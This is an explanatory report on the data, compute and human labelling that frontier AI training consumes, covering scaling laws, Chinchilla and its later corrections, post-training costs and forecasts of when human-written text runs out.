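# Why frontier AI training keeps demanding more data, compute and labelling, and whether that demand is likely to fall

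## What training a frontier model consumes, and four meanings of demand

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the best models behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models are large neural networks that read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Training sets a network's billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it writes.

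Training a frontier model takes data, computing time and human work. Developers measure text and other data in tokens. They measure time on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), in GPU-hours or by the number of arithmetic operations performed (FLOP). They also pay people to write examples, compare answers, set tasks and look for faults. Each stage of training uses a different mix of these inputs, so a saving at one stage can leave the needs of the others unchanged.

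### Collecting and filtering text

Much of the text comes from crawlers, programs that copy public web pages. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure to the European Union about Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from the company's own crawler, licensed datasets, chats from users who allow it, printed texts, and synthetic data (text written by other models). The disclosure form has only broad size bands, and Anthropic ticked the highest, more than 10 trillion tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens.

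Raw web pages are poor training material, and developers throw most of them away. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes an open pipeline that turned 96 snapshots of Common Crawl into 15 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the pipeline's steps. Software first extracts the text from the web files, removes adult sites using a blocklist, keeps pages that a classifier identifies as English, and filters out repetitive or low-quality pages. It then deletes near-duplicates within each snapshot and applies another round of quality rules.

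How much text is left after filtering depends on how strict the developer is. FineWeb also used a classifier to score pages for educational value. Pages scoring 2 or more contained 5.4 trillion tokens, and those scoring 3 or more contained 1.3 trillion, less than a tenth of FineWeb's 15 trillion.

Text can be reused, unlike a GPU-hour or an hour of an expert's time. Any number of companies can train on the same Common Crawl pages, and a company can use them again for its next model. But a developer can run out of good text that its earlier models have not seen.

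### Pretraining, loss and the compute rule

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in the collected text. At every position, it gives a probability to each token that might follow. Loss measures how badly it predicts. At a single position, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of about 0.69 there, and a model that gave it 1 per cent has a loss of about 4.6. Developers average the loss over many tokens. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the average.

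Loss cannot fall to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Many words could follow "She walked into the", and even a perfect model could only give each of them its true probability. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) states formally that the lowest possible loss equals the conditional entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty that remains about the next token given everything before it. Progress in pretraining therefore means bringing the loss closer to this minimum.

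A simple rule gives the compute of a training run for a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token:

compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to change each parameter (the backward pass) takes about twice as many, another 4. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early paper from OpenAI, gives the rule as 6 × parameters × batch size × training steps, where batch size times steps is the number of tokens processed. Because the rule is a product, a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) restates the problem Hoffmann and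 colleagues posed in 2022, which is to find the split that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

For a dense model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) trained on 10 trillion tokens of text (10¹³), the rule gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Converting that into chip time requires the speed of real chips. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The version with 32 billion parameters processed 1,960 tokens per second on each H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, which by the rule is about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that speed the imaginary model would need about 4.4 million GPU-hours, or some 18 days on 10,000 chips. At the paper's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $9 million.

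Real runs are less efficient than this. At full speed, the main pretraining phase of Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model, which covered 5.5 trillion tokens, would have taken about 780,000 GPU-hours. It took about 980,000 because the team had to restart after crashes and fix engineering problems. Frontier runs are also far bigger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said pretraining can last months on tens of thousands of chips, in an interview reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

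Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these models, the rule uses the number of parameters active per token instead of the total, as *ÜberWeb* (2026) does in its tally of open models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token. For training on 33 trillion tokens, the rule gives roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Using all the parameters would give more than thirty times as much.

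### Post-training: examples, ratings and checkable tasks

A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers by the same next-token method as in pretraining. The main input is skilled human work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of a forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 12,700 training prompts at this step, of which contractors wrote 11,295. The step takes little chip time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters took about 40 GPU-hours. Models now write many of the examples, which replaces labour with chip time. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek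 used 5,000 GPU-hours to create the fine-tuning data.

The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For an open question such as "explain this contract to a tenant", the score has to be based on human judgement. In the OpenAI work, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so about 33,000 prompts produced hundreds of thousands of comparisons. OpenAI used these to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. The main model then practised on about 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers.

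Developing a frontier model still involves paid human work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company hires workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Contrary Research, which writes for investors, reports that as of August 2026 Data Annotation, a subsidiary of the labelling company Surge AI, advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists such as lawyers and doctors.

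RL does not need human ratings when a computer can check the answer, as with a maths problem that has a known solution or a program that can be run against a set of tests. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with no supervised examples, using only rule-based scores for correct answers and proper format. People still have to write the tasks and checkers, and they increasingly build RL environments, which are simulated workplaces with automatic scoring.

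This stage mainly consumes chip time, because the model generates the text it trains on. A single task might require 16 attempts of 5,000 tokens each, or 80,000 tokens, before any learning happens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extends the compute rule to cover this work. It adds one forward pass to generate the attempts and another to run a reference copy of the model over them. Each pass takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes the usual 6, for a total of about 10.

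DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 hours on the same 512 chips, using about 142,000 GPU-hours in total. In the study with the 8-billion-parameter model, the final RL run took about 1,000 GPU-hours, 25 times as many as the fine-tuning, and the experiments around it brought the total to about 20,000.

The split between pretraining and post-training varies a lot. For *EngGPT2* (2026), whose training cost about €500,000 in total, pretraining took about 235,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours and post-training about 4,000. The Olmo team spent about 47 days on the pretrained model and 9 on post-training, then continued its best RL run for another 21 days on fewer chips. Both models are small by frontier standards, and their split may not hold for larger ones. Anthropic's description of Opus 5's training lists the stages but not the chip time for any of them.

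### Testing and release

Developers test a model many times before releasing it, which takes both chips and people. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their 32-billion-parameter model, they trained for 36 hours and then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming versions. Reasoning models take more computing to test because they write long answers. Anthropic evaluated several snapshots of Opus 5 during training and ran most of the tests itself, while outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, ran others.

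A model's parameters stop changing at release, so what it has learned about the world stays fixed. Anthropic released Opus 5 in late July 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. After release, the model uses chips for inference, the work of answering customers, and the computing this takes grows with use.

### Four meanings of demand

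When people say that demand for AI training will rise or fall, they may mean any of four quantities.

**Demand per training run** is what goes into the final training run that produces the released model. For the imaginary model above, it is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 10 trillion tokens, plus the human work of post-training.

**Demand per company** is everything that one developer uses in a year, including failed runs, experiments, data generation, the human work behind them, and the compute used for inference. Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure was $8.95 billion in the six months to June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion for the same months in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). This covers both training models and running them for customers.

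**Demand across the industry** adds up all developers. It can grow even if no company spends more, simply because new companies enter.

**Demand per fixed level of ability** is the minimum a developer needs to reach a given standard, such as a certain test score. It falls whenever methods improve. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's new small model matches the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro while using far fewer parameters per token. The comparison rests on the company's own tests, and fewer active parameters do not prove that training took less compute, which depends just as much on the number of tokens.

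This last quantity can fall while the others rise. In an invented example, two companies each use 10 units of compute in year one on a final run that scores 60 on some test, and 5 units on experiments. By year two, better methods have cut the compute needed for a score of 60 to 4 units, but both companies now want a higher score. Each uses 30 units on a run that scores 80 and 15 on experiments, and a third company enters the field and does the same.

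| Units of compute | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| One final run | 10 | 30 |
| One company | 15 | 45 |
| The whole industry | 30 | 135 |
| Reaching a score of 60 | 10 | 4 |

If the companies had stopped at 60, each final run would have shrunk to 4 units. How the upper rows change depends on how far developers raise their targets when a given result takes fewer resources to reach.

There are four competing views of future demand, and they do not all concern the same row of that table. The first is that larger runs will keep producing models good enough to justify their cost, so developers will go on buying more compute and data. The second is that the stock of human-written text is finite and developers have nearly used it up, which would end growth from collecting more text. The third is that better algorithms, cleaner data and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a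 stronger one) will reduce what training needs. The fourth is that shortages of chips, electricity or money, or government rules, will stop the growth first, even if larger runs would still have been worth their cost.

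## The view that more compute and data keep paying

People who expect training demand to keep growing give two reasons. The first is that measurements show a language model's loss falling along a smooth curve when developers increase its parameters, training text and compute in the right proportions. Developers can estimate that curve from small runs, so a company can forecast the loss of an expensive run before paying for it. The second is that customers move quickly to the best model available, so a company that stops enlarging its runs risks losing them.

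### The first scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an OpenAI paper co-written by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, describes experiments on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each input, which means that multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplied the loss by the same fraction. With ample text, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent. The researchers expected the curves to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it in the range they tested.

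"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens. If the advice had held up, demand for text would have grown slowly.

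### Chinchilla and its correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they set nine compute budgets and used each to train models of several sizes, training the smaller models on more text. For each budget, final loss was lowest at an intermediate size. The best size and the best number of training tokens both grew roughly as the square root of compute, so a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the tokens.

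Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. A run reaches its lowest loss when the rate declines over the run's whole planned length. The 2020 team set every schedule for about 130 billion tokens and took some readings part-way through, before the rate had come down. Those readings made short runs look worse than they would have been with schedules matched to their length, which distorted the estimated benefit of training on more text.

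Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as many tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

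They also fitted a formula to all their runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the lowest possible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The second term shrinks as N grows and the third as D grows, at speeds set by the exponents α and β respectively.

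The constants in the original paper were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours off a published chart, then refitted the formula. They found that the published exponent for data was rounded too much and that the original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit. The DeepMind team confirmed the second fault.

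| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The last row matters most for data demand because, at a given compute budget, a developer who aims for 70 tokens per parameter needs nearly twice as much text as one who aims for 20. The corrected figure agrees with the valley experiment and with how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) then found that parameter counts in the 2022 paper were off by up to 15 per cent from those implied by the model shapes it described. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time.

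### Why equal gains need multiplied inputs

If a developer always uses 20 tokens per parameter, compute (6 × N × D) grows with the square of N, so N grows with the square root of compute. Both exponents in the corrected formula are close to 0.36, so the excess loss, the part above the floor E, falls roughly as compute to the power −0.18. The compute needed to reach a given excess loss therefore scales as that excess to the power −5.6.

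Cutting the excess from 0.3 to 0.2 takes about 10 times the compute. A further cut of the same size, from 0.2 to 0.1, takes almost 50 times as much again. The corrected constants give the following values:

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²² | 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.314 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.138 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.061 |
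| 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 0.027 |

Each row uses 100 times the compute of the row before it, and the improvement shrinks from 0.176 to 0.077 to 0.034. The lower rows lie far outside the range of the original experiments, whose largest model had 16 billion parameters. The formula contains no point at which extra compute stops helping, so supporters of continued growth take it to mean that a larger run will do better. Sceptics can point to the shrinking improvements in the same table.

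### Tests of the laws in 2025 and 2026

Whether a company should trust such a forecast depends on how well the curve holds far beyond the runs used to fit it. The Marin Community, a group that publishes its models openly, tested this with its Delphi family of models. It fitted a scaling law to small runs and registered a forecast in advance for a model with 25 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens with about 10²³ FLOP. The forecast used 1/300 of the compute of the run and came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss.

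That result depended on using one training recipe for all the Delphi runs and on the team's own scaling law. *Meta Models* (2026) reports an outside check on seven of the larger Delphi runs. The team's forecast missed the true loss by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the small runs missed by 0.149. The second error is larger than the excess loss of the 100-billion-parameter model in the table, although the two figures come from different test texts. A company that relied on the plain formula could badly misjudge the results of a large run.

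One source of error is the way the formula adds the two penalties as though they were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined 404 runs from an existing collection and 134 of their own at Meta. The Chinchilla formula was accurate for balanced models but several per cent off for lopsided ones, such as a large model trained on little text. They added one exponent, k:

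L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k equals 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On the largest runs, well outside the fitted range, the change cut the average error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent for Meta's own models, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent for the other collection. Enlarging model and text together also lowered the loss by more than enlarging either alone, which gives developers a reason to keep enlarging both.

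The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain at the frontier, because the best ratios differed by up to a factor of 100 when Videau and colleagues extended both formulas to frontier budgets. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that the ratio holds despite errors in the 2022 data, but they kept the Chinchilla formula itself, so their check could not reveal this problem.

According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), a forecast's margin of error grows with the logarithm of its distance from the pilot runs, and a change in training method or data can shift the scaling curve itself. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. With thorough tuning, however, the paper's own experiments found laws that held even for models of a few million parameters.

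### How fast training has grown

Developers have acted as though larger training runs are worthwhile. The research institute Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI*, a web page updated in November 2026, that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Among the top five models, the total growth is about 10,000 times. Training costs have risen more slowly, at 3.5 times a year, because each dollar buys more computing. The difference implies that compute per dollar has improved about 1.4 times a year, close to the 1.49 times that Epoch AI reports for chips since 2023.

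The compute came from more chips, longer runs and better chips. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI, which covers a longer period starting in 2018 and finds total growth of about 4.2 times a year, gives each one's yearly rate:

| Source of growth | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 |
| Length of the run | 1.53 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 |

Training runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because there are better uses for the time, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. After that, developers who want to keep training compute growing at the same rate will need to add chips even faster, if enough are available.

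Spending by individual companies has also grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17 times between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. These totals include serving customers, which took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so they don't measure growth in training alone.

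### How much text the growth requires

The square-root rule turns growth in compute into growth in text. If a developer keeps r tokens for every parameter, then N = D/r, and the compute rule becomes C = 6D²/r. Solving for D gives:

D = √(r × C / 6)

As long as r stays fixed, tokens grow as the square root of compute, whatever the value of r. If compute grows fivefold each year, tokens grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Over three years, compute grows 125-fold and tokens grow about 11-fold. The exponents in the corrected Chinchilla fit give 10.5-fold token growth over the same period, while the 2020 advice would have given only 3.7-fold.

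Developers have reason to use more than 20 tokens per parameter, because the classical scaling laws minimise loss for a given training budget without counting the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run for every customer request. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends this to models that answer each question several times, where a low cost per attempt matters even more. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model had about 170 tokens per parameter, with 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining phase. A developer who raised training compute 125 times and moved from 20 to 80 tokens per parameter would need about 22 times as much text.

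Mixture-of-experts models have pushed token counts up further. By the compute rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 17 times Chinchilla's compute. The square-root rule would give it about 4 times Chinchilla's text, but DeepSeek trained it on 24 times as much. The model uses only a small share of its parameters on each token, so the same compute can process far more text. For a developer that is also reducing the compute needed per token, the true growth could be well above 2.2 times a year.

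These calculations all assume that developers can find enough text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) notes that the classical scaling laws describe a model trained once on fresh text, with compute as the only limit. A developer that runs short of new text has to use extra compute to train repeatedly on the text it already has.

### Lower loss and useful skills

Scaling laws predict loss, but customers pay for working code and correct answers. Loss can be a poor measure of these because it is an average over every token, including the many that are easy to guess. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, for example, the only hard one might be the answer to a sum. If a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, it has gained a useful skill, but the average loss over the passage falls by only 0.004. A small fall in loss can therefore accompany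 a large gain in ability, though it can also come from slightly better guesses at ordinary words.

In 2022, Chinchilla scored higher on MMLU than the 63.4 per cent that a group of competitive forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. But it scored lower than Gopher in four of the benchmark's 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

Later studies found a similar pattern. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) covers 255 models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. As compute grew, scores in different academic subjects moved closer together, while results for regional English dialects depended on how many people speak them. Risky behaviours linked to capability and influence also increased during pretraining. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that researchers often cannot predict new capabilities.

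Some forecasters try to predict models' skills. The Marin Community predicts its models' loss from compute, then uses the loss to predict their scores on tests of knowledge, coding and school mathematics. The second step needs evidence from existing models, so it works only for skills that someone has already measured.

The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Training compute multiplied each year over the same period, so these steady gains are roughly what supporters of scaling would expect. However, the index is a poor test of the pretraining laws because the period begins with OpenAI's first reasoning models, and models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. Loss curves also could not settle the 2025 arguments over OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, because those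 arguments were about how much more useful the models were.

### The cost of falling behind

Even when gains get more expensive, a company may have to buy them because its rivals will. Anthropic made this argument in the prospectus for its planned share sale. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the company says in it that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic added in the revised version that it may be unable to train competitive models without enough compute. A company raising money has an interest in presenting its spending as unavoidable, but the revenue figures support the claim.

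More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) notes that many of its largest clients have no long-term contract and could leave, and that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 per cent in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes part of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practice relative to OpenAI's, and notes claims that the season also reduced use. Revenue still grew, so the weak period did not drive customers away altogether.

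Falling prices add to the pressure. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the investment research firm Morningstar that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. A company that had kept selling the same model would now earn about 3 per cent as much per token as it did at the end of 2024.

Fear of rivals also makes it hard for any one company to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow the development of more powerful models, but thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as meaning that the company will not slow down unless others do too. Anthropic also warns investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that lack similar limits.

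Competition raises demand for compute only while larger training runs are among the cheapest ways to improve a model, because customers reward a better model however its developer made it. If better methods can produce the same gains, rivals could compete through those instead. In practice a company can use both, and while its rivals are enlarging their runs, it has little reason to use the savings from better methods to shrink its own.

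Competition would also matter less if customers accepted models slightly behind the best. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the leading closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI figures cited by TechCentral.ie. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests between AI models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. But nearly two-thirds of spending on the platform went to Anthropic.

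## The view that human-written text will run out

If training runs need at least twice as much text each year, developers will eventually use up all the public writing worth training on. On this second view, the scaling laws may well hold, but one of their inputs, text, stops growing. The most detailed case for this view is Epoch AI's forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (2022). Villalobos, Ho and colleagues first expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024, then revised the paper in 2024 and moved the most likely date to 2028.

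### Counting the text on the public web

The revised forecast starts with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a stand-in and estimated that it holds about 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The team instead simulated the uncertainty in each input and got a median of 510 trillion, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

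As a check, they estimated how much people write. Using figures from the large online platforms, they estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Scaling this by the number of internet users in each year and adding up the years gave 3,100 trillion. That total is an upper bound because it includes private posts and other pages that search engines cannot reach.

New writing adds little to the stock of text each year. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, as dead links offset new pages. The team assumed that the stock grows by between 0 and 10 per cent a year.

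### Adjusting for quality and repeated use

Drawing on earlier filtering experiments, the team judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens are about 12 per cent of the 130 trillion that the team estimates Common Crawl holds, though FineWeb keeps only English. Its strictest educational subset is about 1 per cent of that total. A developer that filtered this strictly would run out of text much sooner than the forecast implies.

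The second adjustment raises the estimate, because a developer can train on the same text several times, in complete passes called epochs. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) allowed repetition to multiply the stock by up to five. For example, keeping 20 per cent of 510 trillion tokens and counting them three times gives 306 trillion. Their revised estimate of the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

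The 2022 version assumed a stock of only 10 trillion, because it counted books, papers and similar edited writing as about half of all high-quality text. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than edited collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Counting repeated training on the same text raised it by another factor of two to five.

### What a repeated token is worth

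The allowance for repetition is based on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and about 9 billion parameters, varying the amount of unique text and the number of passes over it. One comparison used two models with 8.7 billion parameters, each trained on a total of about 178 billion tokens. The first model's tokens were all unique, while the second went through 44 billion unique tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5 per cent higher, and models trained with up to four passes did about as well on tests of practical tasks as those trained on fresh text.

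The researchers fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first. The constant 15 comes from their fit. For small R the formula counts repeats as almost equal to fresh text, but each further pass adds less:

| Passes over the same text | Worth in fresh text, as a multiple of U |
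|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| No limit | 16.0 |

By this formula, the fivefold stretch in the forecast takes just under six passes. The formula fails for extreme repetition because it cannot represent a model getting worse during training, as some models trained for 44 passes did.

A newer experiment is less favourable to repetition. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained small models on 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and compared each with models of the same size trained on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. But the average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300.

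Those results imply that, at 20 tokens per parameter, five passes over the text are equivalent to having about three times as much text, compared with 4.5 times under the 2023 formula. At 300 tokens per parameter, ten passes are equivalent to about 5.5 times as much. The forecast's fivefold limit is therefore about right for developers who train small models on a great deal of text, but high for those who follow the Chinchilla ratio.

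A developer that has run out of new text can make less use of repetition with each larger model it builds. Chai and Xiong trained a series of models on the same 1 billion unique tokens. The number of passes that gave the lowest loss fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique text along with model size, the best number of passes hardly changed. Repeating blocks of text back to back also gave a much higher loss than spreading the repeats across the run.

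### When demand meets the stock

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Training sets had grown 2.4 times a year (interval 1.9 to 3.0), and the largest in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens. A second projection started from forecasts of the largest training runs and converted their compute into the amount of text they would use, applying the square-root rule with 20 tokens per parameter. It matches the historical trend until about 2030 and then slows, because chips, electricity and money limit compute. They gave the two projections equal weight.

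A training dataset of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 that grows 2.4-fold each year reaches 58 trillion in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028, which is more than the estimated stock. The team's 80 per cent interval for when datasets reach the size of the stock is 2026 to 2032. They expect a training run on the whole stock to take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The date when human-written text runs out depends far more on how fast training sets grow than on how much text exists. Ten times as much text would delay that date by about two and a half years if training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and by almost six years if they grew by a factor of 1.5.

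Developers would reach the limit sooner if they trained smaller models on more text to save on running costs. Using five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter moves the date to 2027. In the team's model of costs and revenue, a factor as high as 100 could maximise profits, which would have used up the stock by 2025.

### Checking the forecast against disclosed training sets

The forecast is now old enough to compare with the models that followed it. The 2024 figures below come from Villalobos and colleagues, and the later figures come from the developers' disclosures.

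| Model | Year | Tokens | Share of a 300-trillion stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 2024 | 12 trillion | 4% |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion | 5% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters (main phase) | 2025 | 5.5 trillion | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | more than 10 trillion | more than 3% |

DeepSeek's figure is well below the 58 trillion tokens that the central trend gives for 2026, and close to the 35 trillion implied by the slowest growth in the team's interval. From Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest disclosed figure grew by a factor of about 2.2 in two years, or 1.5 a year. If that pace continued, a single run would not use 300 trillion tokens until about 2032. However, two models from different companies are weak evidence of a trend, and the largest training sets may belong to companies that don't disclose their size.

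Closed developers reveal very little about the size of their training sets. OpenAI did not report GPT-4's, and Google did not report Gemini Ultra's. Villalobos and colleagues estimated 13 trillion tokens for each by assuming about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of compute and 20 tokens per parameter. Anthropic's disclosure to the European Union gives only a minimum. Even an exact total would not show how much fresh human writing a model was trained on, because a count of training tokens can include synthetic text and repeats.

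The method used for GPT-4 can also greatly underestimate the size of a training set, as it does for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek trained on about 670 tokens for each parameter active per token, roughly 34 times the forecast's standard ratio. A developer that kept this ratio and used 100 times the compute, about 10²⁷ FLOP, would need 330 trillion tokens. At Epoch AI's fivefold annual growth in compute, that level of compute is less than three years away, and it is a fiftieth of the level at which the forecast expects the stock to run out. Designs like DeepSeek's could therefore bring the limit closer, even though training sets have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed.

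### Text that developers cannot freely use

The estimate counts everything Google has indexed, whether or not the owners allow AI companies to train on it. Some owners now refuse, and in July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Such blocks do not affect copies that developers already hold, so they hurt new entrants more than companies with large archives. Other owners sell access, including News Corp and the Associated Press, which have licensed their articles to OpenAI.

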